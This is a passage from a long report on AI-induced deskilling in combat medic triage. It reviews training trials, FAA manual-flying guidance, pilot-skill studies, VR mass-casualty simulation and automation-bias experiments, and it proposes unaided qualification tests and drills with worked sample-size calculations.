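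Other trials did compare ways of teaching. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 radiology residents learned to read breast ultrasound by studying alone, with detection software, or from an expert. Their average scores after training were 38, 52 and 54, respectively. Software that nearly matches a teacher would be valuable where teachers are scarce, but the groups were tiny and studying alone is a weak comparison.

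In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, 30 medical students learned to find broken hips on X-rays. Those who practiced with software that highlighted the fracture improved from 75.7% to 84.9%, and the others from 75.9% to 78.7%. The AI group also took an extra test with the software during training, so part of its gain may come from seeing more X-rays. A similar trial with chest X-rays found no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, which reviews both trials, notes that the chest software was less accurate and that students practiced on only 15 cases, compared with 100 for hips. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education*, among 74 Danish dental students, those who used AI to look for early tooth decay in their first session did no better in the second, without it, than those who had not used it.

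### Answers, feedback and who asks for them

The residents' aided scores don't measure learning, and without them the results conflict less. They are still mixed, and the most plausible explanation is that only some learners had to work out an answer before they saw one. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could skip that step more easily than those given hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9% of the AI users had the chatbot do the work throughout, while 61% used it mainly to help them understand. That 9% showed no advantage in unaided essays a week later. In Liu's experiment, which found harm, 61% of participants mainly wanted answers.

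This comparison is loose because the researchers defined the groups differently, and it only partly fits CADe, which draws its box whether or not the trainee has looked. But a trainee still has to steer the colonoscope, expose the lining behind each fold and decide whether the box contains a polyp. At the 26 false alarms per colonoscopy that Barkun's team cites, a trainee would reject about 13,000 boxes over 500 examinations. A supervisor was also present. All this gives trainees a good deal of practice in judging the software's output, which the engineers who pasted in finished code did not get.

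Triage aids are closer to the chatbot that gives answers. APPRAISE shows a risk level and RoboScout shows a colored pin. Neither gives hints, and a recruit who is short of time has a strong incentive to copy what the screen shows. Instructors could hide the aid's reading until the recruit has tagged the casualty and then use it as feedback, but they don't really need to, because they decide what is wrong with the simulated casualty. The recruit can check the tag against that instead of against a prediction that might be wrong.

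There is also a little evidence that people gain more from AI once they know the work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. That supports teaching triage before the software, but it is one result from an office job.

### What new medics would have to do unaided

An unaided qualification does not need to cover everything an aid can do. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. No medic can calculate compensatory reserve from a pulse wave by hand, and a test should not ask for it. It should cover what the medic would have to do with a dead battery and what the medic needs to notice that the aid is wrong. For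 triage, that suggests four tasks:

- Make the first pass through a group of casualties within a time limit, separating the urgent from the rest and stopping major bleeding on the way.
- Find a casualty who is bleeding internally, with normal readings and no visible wound, from his skin, belly, answers and the way he was hurt.
- Go back to casualties on the second pass and change the priority of one who has deteriorated.
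- Reassign priorities, including expectant, after the number of helicopter seats changes, and explain the decision.

The pass mark, like the minimum score for refreshers, should count undertriage separately. How many urgent casualties the test includes matters as much as the mark. Suppose that recruits may miss one urgent casualty in ten, and compare a strong recruit, who would recognize 95% of them in the long run, with a weak one who would recognize 80%. If each casualty is an independent chance to make a mistake, the binomial distribution gives their chances of passing:

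| Urgent casualties in the test | Misses allowed | Strong recruit passes | Weak recruit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 38% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% | 21% |
| 40 | 4 | 95% | 8% |

A single exercise with ten urgent casualties would let more than a third of the weak recruits pass. The test also needs non-urgent casualties and a limit on how many of them a recruit may tag as urgent. Otherwise, anyone could pass by tagging every casualty as urgent. Allowing one miss in ten is a judgment, and a stricter school could defend a lower figure.

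The Emirati trainees' rapid decline after their course suggests waiting before giving a recruit the aid, even once he has passed. Passing shows that he can learn triage, but not that he will retain it. A school or the recruit's first unit could repeat a shorter version of the course after about eight weeks and issue the aid then. Lessons with the aid should include casualties for whom its reading is wrong, so that recruits learn how far to trust a Level II reading. After that, keeping the skill depends on recurrent drills.

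Passing a triage test without the software would also give each medic a baseline score. Without one, researchers can't tell a medic who has lost the skill from one who never had it, and commanders can't tell whether the software is more accurate than the medic using it.

### Current practice and course hours

Medical schools have moved toward teaching students to reason without relying on AI, and AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, describes three examples. At the University of Georgia, Youngjin Cho advises students to use their own brains first and check AI second. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. A curriculum committee at the University of Missouri added assignments in which students look for mistakes in an AI model's output. None of these approaches requires students to pass an unaided exam before they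 may use AI. They depend on instructors and on students' self-discipline, and Cho reports that students with a question now go straight to an AI tool.

US combat medics largely qualify without triage aids because most of these aids are still prototypes. The training for APPRAISE covers how to use the app but not how to sort casualties without it. When aids reach the basic courses, instructors will have to choose how much hands-on triage to keep, and they could easily replace some of it with lessons on the device.

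The main objection is time. The Tactical Combat Casualty Care course for medics allows at most eight hours for assessment. A test with 40 urgent casualties and 40 others, at one minute each, would take 80 minutes per recruit, or a sixth of that time, not counting retakes. Providing actors and instructors would be a bigger burden than the time itself, and the course would still have to teach recruits to use the software.

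The cost is worth paying if the aid is unavailable often enough. Let G be the number of percentage points by which unaided training improves a medic's accuracy when the aid is off, C the number of points it costs when the aid is on, because the hours came out of lessons on the device, and f the share of casualties the medic sees without a working aid. Unaided training comes out ahead when

f × G > (1 − f) × C, or f > C / (G + C)

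If G were 17 points, the gap between the two groups of engineers, and C were 2, the test would be worthwhile only if the aid were unavailable for more than about one casualty in ten. If the school could run the test without cutting lessons on the device, C would be zero and any failure of the aid would justify the test. The formula leaves out the benefit of a skilled medic catching the aid's errors while it is on, so the true threshold is probably lower. The 17 points come from a programming quiz, and nobody has measured G for triage.

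In a large war, armies may also need medics sooner than trainees can pass a strict test. A half-trained medic with a good software aid would probably be better than no medic. The test would keep the aid from beginners, who gain most from correct advice, as the medical students reading electrocardiograms did. A sensible rule could let commanders issue the aid early in an emergency if they record who has not yet qualified and don't send those medics out alone.

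An army could test the proposal at its medic school by randomly assigning some classes to learn triage unaided and others to use the aid from the first day. It would then test everyone without the aid at the end of the course and again eight weeks later. If the effect were as large as it was for the engineers, about 30 recruits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were as small as the one among Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates, the school would need about 200 in each group. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice because recruits in the same class share an instructor.

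## Manual flying rules for pilots and unaided triage drills for medics

A medic who has qualified in triage without AI will still lose the skill without practice. Airline pilots have the same problem because automation does most of the flying. US regulators already urge airlines to let pilots practice without it. Medics could borrow parts of this system, although there is little evidence that it maintains pilots' skills.

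### What US regulators ask of airlines

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls to follow a route that the pilots entered into the flight management computer before departure. Pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, warning airlines that manual handling errors had increased. The FAA said continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low and to cover manual flying in training.

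The FAA gave more detail four years later in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It said airlines should encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain should decide when, taking into account weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It later drew up a survey to ask 324 operators how they had responded, so it evidently did not know how many had followed the advice.

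The FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives the fullest guidance. It repeats most of the 2017 advice and adds that airlines should regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand. The FAA also warns that the standard exercises may not show pilots' real skill because pilots know them so well. It suggests less familiar tests, such as flying an approach by hand from 20 miles out with no guidance from the cockpit displays or air traffic control.

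The eCFR's *Pilots*, a section of the federal rules for airlines, is binding, unlike the alerts and the circular. It requires every pilot to practice certain maneuvers by hand in an advanced simulator at least every 24 months, including slow flight, recovery from an upset, a departure and arrival on instruments, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also practice recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

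The airspeed exercise resembles the emergency on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. As Rogelberg (2025) recounts in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, ice crystals disrupted the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had not been effectively trained to fly by hand in those conditions, and all 228 people on board died.

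The law also requires pilots to fly other maneuvers by hand during training. Those listed in the 2022 circular include a takeoff and an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. The airline and the captain largely decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

### Sixteen pilots with the automation off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. Each pilot did all the flying, while a second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

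The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew the arrival by hand, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed the assigned speed on seven of 48 occasions, compared with four when the autopilot was on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Navigation was much worse. With the flight management computer off, pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart, as they had all learned early in their training. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed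 the whole exercise without such an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of failures:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots the fault led into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 left their assigned heading |
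| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not identify the faulty instrument. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters deviated from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no cockpit instrument gave a reliable airspeed. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times.

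About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that pilots keep the skill by following what the computer is doing and lose it when they stop paying attention. However, less careful pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse without one causing the other.

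The study does not prove that automation caused the errors, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no group that had flown without automation. Sixteen volunteers also can't represent all airline pilots. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Their skills decayed from lack of practice, with no automation involved.

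### What the pilots' results suggest for triage

Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike and tend to last once learned well, while cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

Much of triage falls into the second group. A medic has to remember who still needs a first check, notice that a quiet casualty has become confused, and decide who gets the last helicopter seat. These tasks are much more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than holding it level. If the comparison holds, a medic who has relied on a triage app for a year may still apply a good tourniquet but lose track of the casualties or forget to go back to one. The medic may also notice an odd reading but never check the casualty's skin or belly, just as five pilots noticed a faulty altimeter but never looked at another one.

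The comparison is weaker for hands-on skills. Nursing students who learned newborn resuscitation kept their written knowledge for two months but became slower at performing it, the reverse of the pilots' pattern. The most likely explanation is that the pilots had thousands of hours of practice, while the students had one short course. Casner and colleagues say that their conclusion applies only to people who first mastered the skill. Medics may have mastered tourniquets but are unlikely to have mastered surgical airways, so units would need to keep practicing surgical airways by hand too.

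The pilots' habits suggest that individuals may not practice enough when left to decide for themselves. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two sometimes switched both off, and none practiced navigating by beacon alone. Casner and colleagues conclude that following the flight director by hand probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, a medic who takes every pulse by hand but lets the app choose the priority gets no practice in choosing priorities.

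### A triage drill without the software

No study has tested a triage drill designed to prevent skill loss from AI, so this drill is a proposal. Experts first agree on the priority of each of 20 simulated casualties. Each medic then sorts the casualties in the usual two passes, with the app and the monitor off. Twenty minutes for both passes is a reasonable starting point, which the unit can adjust after timing some experienced medics.

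The instructor reveals a sign only when the medic looks for it. For example, the actor winces only when the medic presses on the actor's belly, and the instructor gives a breathing rate only after the medic has counted breaths. The drill should include the hard parts of the unaided qualification test: a hidden bleed, a casualty who gets worse between passes and the loss of a helicopter seat.

The drill cases should change every time. Seven of Casner's pilots said that their airline at least sometimes had them practice with puzzling instruments, yet they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. In some drills, the app could also fail halfway through without warning, leaving old risk levels on the screen, and the medic would have to decide which to trust. Units should score these drills separately,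 because they test taking over from the software as well as working alone.

Scoring should count errors in each direction separately. Suppose a set has six urgent casualties, six priority and eight routine, and two medics each sort 16 of the 20 correctly:

| | Medic A | Medic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priorities | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Priority too low | 4 of 12 (33%) | 0 of 12 |
| Priority too high | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 (29%) |
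| Urgent casualties recognized | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The undertriage rate excludes the eight routine casualties because their priority can't be set too low, and the overtriage rate excludes the six urgent ones because theirs can't be set too high. Medics A and B are equally accurate, but A leaves half of the urgent casualties waiting, while B wastes some evacuation seats. A unit should send A for more training before B, and that training should concentrate on hidden bleeding.

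If the medic runs out of time before reaching a casualty, scorers should count that casualty as triaged routine, since the casualty would have waited like a routine one. Otherwise a slow, careful medic would score well after triaging only half the casualties.

### Detecting a decline

One drill can tell a medic what to work on, but it takes many more decisions to establish that a unit is getting worse. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% between two rounds of drills. For an 80% chance of detecting that, the formula for the colonoscopy trial, with two rates instead of four, gives the number of triage decisions needed in each round:

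n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² = 290

Fifteen medics sorting 20 casualties each would make 300 decisions. But this assumes that every decision is independent, and a medic who misses one internal bleed is more likely to miss the next. When the two rounds test different medics, the unit has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of casualties per medic, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between medics. With 20 casualties per medic and a ρ of 0.05, the total nearly doubles.

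Testing the same medics both times is more efficient because a medic who is always strong or always weak no longer distorts the comparison. What then matters is how much medics differ in their change between rounds. If the standard deviation of those changes is s, the number of medics needed is about

7.84 × (s² + 0.37 / m) / 0.10²

The 0.37 is the sum in brackets in the first formula. These are the results for 20 casualties each, rounded up:

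| Who takes the drill | How much medics differ | Medics needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Any medics, if all decisions were independent | No differences | 15 |
| Different medics each round | ρ = 0.05 (accuracy varies by about 9 points) | 29 |
| Different medics each round | ρ = 0.10 (accuracy varies by about 13 points) | 43 |
| The same medics each round | Changes vary by 5 points | 17 |
| The same medics each round | Changes vary by 10 points | 23 |

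Nobody has measured these differences for triage, so a unit would have to estimate them from its own first rounds. Giving each medic more casualties reduces the number of medics needed, up to a point. In the last row, 40 casualties per medic would cut the number of medics from 23 to 16.

A small unit can't detect a ten-point drop this way. Four medics sorting 20 casualties each could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points, even if they all declined equally. To detect smaller drops, they could pool their results with other units' or combine results from several rounds. Over six drills, a medic makes 120 decisions. A medic whose true accuracy is still 80% would get 88 or fewer right about 4% of the time, compared with about 80% of the time for one who has slipped to 70%, so a score of 88 or lower is a workable trigger for extra training.

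Detecting a change in undertriage takes more medics because each set contains few urgent casualties. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of urgent casualties whom medics rate too low, a unit would need about 200 urgent casualties in each round. If each set includes six, that means at least 33 medics.

The casualties in the second round may also be harder than those in the first, which could look like skill loss. To avoid this, half the medics can start with one set of casualties and half with another, then swap for the next round. A real drop would still not prove that the software caused it, since triage skills fade anyway, but a commander can order more practice without knowing the cause.

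### Hospital rules and AI-off days

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have started to adopt their own safeguards. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, chief medical and information officer Sam Amirfar requires staff to be able to do a task unaided before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Banner Health, a US hospital system, reviews every AI tool before trainees get it, partly because its president of academic delivery worries that AI is quietly eroding clinical skills, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

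These measures control who starts using AI and which tools they use. They resemble the unaided qualification test for medics, and do little by themselves to maintain a skill a year later.

AI-off days would give staff regular practice seeing their usual patients without the software, with no need for actors or extra training hours. But the Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their counted examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that decline, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

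Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. When an endoscopist misses a growth on a day without AI, nobody tells him, whereas a drill instructor can tell a medic exactly which casualties he got wrong. AI-off days also suit medics poorly because most have no steady supply of trauma patients. Switching off a triage app in a base clinic that mostly treats coughs and sprained ankles would give them almost no triage practice.

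### Training time, real patients and the lack of trials

A 20-minute drill with a 20-minute debrief would take each medic eight hours a year if the unit ran it monthly. That is more than a fifth of the 36 hours of continuing education that Army medics need per year on average. Running it every second month would halve that time, and the measured decline in triage scores suggests an interval of one to two months. Putting fifteen medics through the drill one at a time would also occupy the actors and instructors for five hours. Other soldiers in the unit could play the casualties, and some rounds could use printed cards, though cards can't test whether a medic finds a tense belly.

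AI-off days raise an ethical problem that drills avoid. If an aid raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and a unit switches it off for one real casualty in ten, one more casualty in every 100 would get the wrong priority. If the aid also failed unexpectedly for one casualty in ten, AI-off days would have to keep medics' unaided accuracy more than ten points higher than it would otherwise be to make up for that harm. The casualties harmed are also not the ones who benefit later.

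Pilots practice manual flying with passengers on board, but the FAA wants them to choose easy conditions, and a second pilot watches the instruments. Similarly, a medic on an ambulance rotation could triage stable patients unaided while a supervisor watches the aid's readings and steps in if needed. In a real mass-casualty event, medics should use any aid that makes them more accurate.

The main weakness in the case for drills is the lack of evidence. No clinical trial has yet shown that any strategy prevents deskilling from AI, according to VietNamNet's Vietnamese news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*. Aviation doesn't supply this evidence either, because the FAA based its guidance on accident and flight data and an industry working group's recommendations. The agency's warning against quotas suggests that nobody knows how much manual flying is enough.

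The better argument for drills is that medics would need them even if AI caused no skill loss. Triage scores fell by a fifth in two months among trainees who had never used an aid, and regular practice improves other emergency skills, such as CPR. A trial could measure the extra effect of drills on medics who use an aid. A random half would do unaided drills for six months, while the other half spent the same time training with the aid on. Everyone would then triage the same casualties unaided. With a ρ of 0.05, detecting a ten-point difference would take about 29 medics in each group, and more if the researchers assigned whole units together.

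Some doctors doubt that every old skill is worth this effort. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. Triage software might improve in the same way and make some manual checks unnecessary. But surgeons work in hospitals with reliable power and colleagues nearby, while an enemy may be trying to jam a medic's equipment. Until an aid works under those conditions, medics need to be able to sort casualties without it.

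## Simulated and virtual-reality mass-casualty triage training

Unaided triage drills depend on simulated casualties because a medic's first mass-casualty event may be a real one. Simulation also lets instructors make the triage software give wrong answers on purpose to see who notices, which they could never do with real patients. There is strong evidence that trainees like virtual reality (VR), weaker evidence that it makes them better at triaging live people, and almost no evidence on combat medics.

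### Cards, actors, manikins and headsets

Most of the studies in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of how well people apply START, used live exercises with actors or manikins. Others used printed scenarios, computer programs or VR headsets. The cheaper forms leave out more of the job:

| Form | What the medic practices | What is missing |
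|---|---|---|
| Casualty cards | Applying the rules quickly to many cases | Finding the signs, since the card lists them |
| Tabletop exercise | Sharing out people, supplies and vehicles as a group | Examining anyone, working alone at speed |
| Screen-based simulation | Choosing whom to check and what to check | Touch, and walking from one casualty to the next |
| Headset VR | Searching a scene full of smoke, sirens and shouting | Cold skin, a tense belly, the weight of a body |
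| Manikins | Tourniquets, needles and airways | Natural speech and behavior |
| Live actors | Questioning, touching and moving among people | Real bleeding, abnormal vital signs, invasive procedures |

Instructors can add fatigue to any of these by holding the exercise after a night without sleep. Noise and a time limit put pressure on a medic, but instructors can't add real danger, because everyone knows that nobody is shooting.

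Paper exercises can make triage look easier than it is. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a review for the German guideline on severe injuries, describes an experiment in which 45 ambulance staff sorted casualties on paper and in an exercise with moulage, makeup that imitates wounds. They recognized top-priority casualties about equally well in both (92% on paper, 91% with moulage), but for second-priority casualties they were right 58% of the time on paper and 45% with moulage. Paper exercises are probably good enough for obvious emergencies, but they may hide a medic's trouble with second-priority casualties.

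VR headsets can cause side effects and may not suit every trainee. Korean researchers split a 30-minute VR session into two halves to reduce side effects, and a Thai trial excluded students with epilepsy, severe motion sickness or a recent concussion. An army that relied on headsets would need another way to train soldiers who may have been concussed by a recent blast.

### Enjoying the training and sorting people correctly

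In *Learner evaluation of an immersive virtual reality mass casualty incident simulator*, 375 people, mostly paramedics, responded to a virtual bombing in a subway station. Of these, 95% recommended the experience for other first responders and 91% found the virtual patients realistic. These ratings are weak evidence of skill, because a trainee can enjoy an exercise and still tag the wrong people.

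Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues (2025) ran a better test, reported in *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 83 Thai paramedic students to a VR exercise, which each student did alone, or a tabletop exercise in groups of four. Both groups heard the same lecture first. The VR group rated its training higher for attention, relevance, confidence and satisfaction (4.7 to 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.2 to 4.4), but both groups scored about 16 out of 20 on a written test straight afterwards.

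A week later, every student sorted ten live actors, using a different triage method for each of three sets:

| Method | Score after VR | Score after tabletop | Seconds per casualty after VR | Seconds per casualty after tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 8.7 | 8.5 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Sort | 14.4 | 12.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| START | 13.1 | 10.9 | 33.3 | 27.8 |

Only the difference in the Sort score was statistically significant. Scores varied much more in the tabletop group than in the VR group (a standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 1.6), so VR may mainly have helped students who would otherwise have done badly. This could be because weaker students in a group of four let the others do the checks.

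The scores don't show how many casualties got the right priority, because students earned a point for each step, one for doing the steps in order and only one for the final decision. The scorers also knew which training each student had received, and the lead researcher had helped develop the VR program. Nine extra seconds per casualty would add about three minutes to a second pass through 20 people. That delay is probably acceptable if the decisions are better, though the time difference could be due to chance.

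Two older trials in the review by Suda and colleagues also tested people in a mass-casualty exercise after practicing with a video game. In one, by Knight's team, 72% of people who played the game tagged all eight casualties correctly, compared with 55% of those who sorted cards. The published P value is 0.02, but a simple comparison of the counts (34 of 47 and 24 of 44) gives about 0.08. The reviewers call the analysis unusual and point to a direct financial conflict of interest. In the other, by Cicero's team, 26 paramedics and paramedic students played a triage game every week for 13 weeks between two disaster drills, while 21 had no triage training. Median accuracy in the second drill was 90% for the players and 80% for the others. This supports regular practice, but it can't show that a game is better than sorting cards.

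Comparisons between VR and live exercises usually measure how people perform during each one. In a study by Mills's team, also in that review, 29 paramedical students did both and correctly allocated an average of 8.0 casualty cards in VR and 8.5 in the live exercise. Ingrassia, Ragazzoni and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual reality and live scenario simulation*, gave medical students the same ten victims in VR or live, with 30 seconds for each. The experiment had 56 students and found no significant difference, according to *Virtual reality-based medical education versus lecture-based method in teaching start triage lessons*. These results suggest that a virtual scene can test triage about as well as actors can. But studies this small could have missed a real difference, and similar scores during the two exercises don't show which one prepares people better for later triage.

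Recent studies have not settled whether VR teaches triage better than other methods. In *Effects of virtual reality-based disaster simulation education on nursing students* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2025), 33 students who trained in VR scored far higher on a triage test than 34 who worked through the same cases on paper, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. However, the test was five written scenarios immediately after training, and the researchers did not assign students at random. *DeepSeek-AI-enhanced virtual reality training for mass casualty management* (2025) compares 196 hospital staff who trained in VR in 2024 with 196 who had attended lectures between 2021 and 2023. The study excluded anyone who did not finish the VR course, so the VR group may simply have been more motivated.

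Suda and colleagues recommend exercises or virtual training to improve triage, but they acknowledge that the evidence is unsatisfactory. None of the seven training studies they reviewed tested combat medics.

### How long the gains last

The Thai trial followed participants for only a week, but ambulance staff who learned a triage method called ASAV were followed for more than two years. Dittmar's team, whose work is also in the German review, found that the staff's accuracy fell from 84% after training to 77% about 15 months later. A year after that, following a refresher, it was 86%. The initial decline was much slower than that of the Emirati soldiers, who lost 20 points in two months, perhaps because ambulance staff deal with patients every day. But only 22 of the 76 people who took the first test came back for the second, and 19 for the third, and those who returned may have been the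 most motivated.

A trial with teenagers suggests that VR may help people remember for longer. In *Virtual reality versus theoretical training in CPR among adolescents*, average scores for knowledge of CPR rose from 3.0 to 8.5 after VR and from 3.1 to 8.8 after ordinary teaching. A year later the averages were 5.8 and 4.3, so the VR group had kept about half of its gain and the other group about a fifth. The trial tested knowledge, not hands-on skill, and remembering the steps of CPR is simpler than sorting casualties. Until a study follows medics for months after VR triage training, units should assume that they need to repeat the training as often as any other triage practice.

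### What it costs

The review *Virtual reality in simulation-based emergency skills training* found cost figures in only three of 34 articles, although researchers often call VR cheap. Mills's team put the cost of a half-day VR course at $712 and a live one at $9,414, excluding infrastructure they already had. Andreatta's team put the cost of developing one fully immersive case at $20,000 to $100,000.

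On those figures, each half-day course in VR saves about $8,700, so a new case would pay for itself after 3 to 12 courses. An army with thousands of medics could easily run that many. But drills need new casualties every time, so a useful VR program would let instructors change the wounds and vital signs themselves instead of paying a developer for each new scene.

Cheaper simulations also exist. In *A Low-Cost, Low-Tech Virtual Mass Casualty Training Simulation for Undergraduate Medical Education*, Kolb, Patel and colleagues (2024) ran a mass-casualty exercise for medical students over Zoom with a shared online whiteboard. A unit could use a similar exercise to practice triage rules and save its actors for practicing physical examination.

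### Simulators built for armies

Several military teams have built simulators, and most of what is known about them comes from the builders. Du, Zhong and colleagues at China's Army Medical University created a ten-person attack drill to teach decision-making and teamwork in battlefield first aid (*A Novel Scenario-Based, Mixed-Reality Platform for Training Nontechnical Skills*, 2022). Zhu, Li and colleagues from Chinese military hospitals developed and deployed a game about tactical casualty care (*A Serious Game for Enhancing Rescue Reasoning Skills*, 2024). In the United States, Couperus, Young and colleagues, several of whom worked at Army hospitals, described a VR trauma trainer (*Immersive Virtual Reality Medical Simulation*, 2020).

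Some of these projects measured little beyond users' opinions. *Creation and application of war trauma treatment simulation software for first aid* describes a program that uses three-dimensional wounds to teach where to press to stop bleeding and where to insert a needle. Seventy-eight students at an army medical college used it and rated it on a questionnaire, but this again measured satisfaction, which is no substitute for observing them treat someone.

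*Augmented reality- virtual reality wartime training of reserve prehospital teams* describes an Israeli pilot in October 2023, after the war in Gaza began, in which reserve paramedics practiced putting in breathing tubes on a manufacturer's prototype. The prototype combined a headset with a real manikin and instruments fitted with sensors, which provided some of the physical feel that ordinary VR lacks. The 30-minute module did not cover triage.

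Civilian research has commercial ties too. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, Kman, Way and colleagues (2025) used a virtual subway bombing to compare ambulance and hospital staff. Their team included employees of the contractors Big Bear AI and CACI. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an army choosing a simulator should ask for a trial by people who don't sell it, with live casualties as the final test.

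### Practicing with an aid that makes mistakes

None of the triage simulations described so far included a faulty decision aid. The best evidence on practicing with one comes from engineering students who looked after a simulated spacecraft.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, taught 88 students to find faults in a simulated spacecraft's life support system without help, and accepted only those who passed a test. They then gave the students an aid that diagnosed each fault and offered to repair it, warned them that it was imperfect, and told them always to check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

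Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20.4%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, a commission error, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Everyone had heard the same warning, so the students who saw the aid fail seem to have learned something from the failure that they had not learned from the warning. They also checked more of the relevant readings (97.4%, compared with 92.0%) without taking significantly longer. With only 11 errors in total, the size of the effect is uncertain.

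The kind of failure that trainees experience also matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same sort of task with 23 students. In training, the aid stayed silent during two of ten faults for about half of them, while the rest were only told that it could fail. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 18% of the first group overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But when the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of both groups accepted it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but watched no more closely when the aid was silent.

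In triage training, then, planting false priorities would probably not teach a medic to keep checking casualties when no alarm sounds, so the exercise also needs silent failures. By the second silent failure, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others (22% overlooked it). A single failure may therefore be enough to teach the lesson, and it is much better for a medic to experience it in an exercise than with real casualties.

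However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft results don't quite contradict that, since two students with experience of failure still went along with the aid, but they suggest that training can reduce the problem. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* challenges the use of planted errors more directly. Residents who had seen a run of correct suggestions accepted no more wrong ones afterwards than residents who had not. If trust doesn't build up that way in medicine, planted errors have less of it to undo.

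People don't always learn from bad advice, either. In a 2026 pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses judged two series of written cases, each with 11 wrong AI recommendations. They accepted each series' first wrong recommendation in 28 of 68 responses (41%) and wrong recommendations overall in 374 of 748 (50%). The cases differed in difficulty, so the rise may mean nothing, but there is no sign that participants grew more careful.

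Feedback could explain why the students learned and the nurses apparently didn't. When a spacecraft repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red, so the student soon knew the aid had failed. A written case doesn't change after a wrong answer, but in a simulation the instructor can have the actor playing the casualty collapse ten minutes after the medic tags him as routine.

### Teaching caution without teaching distrust

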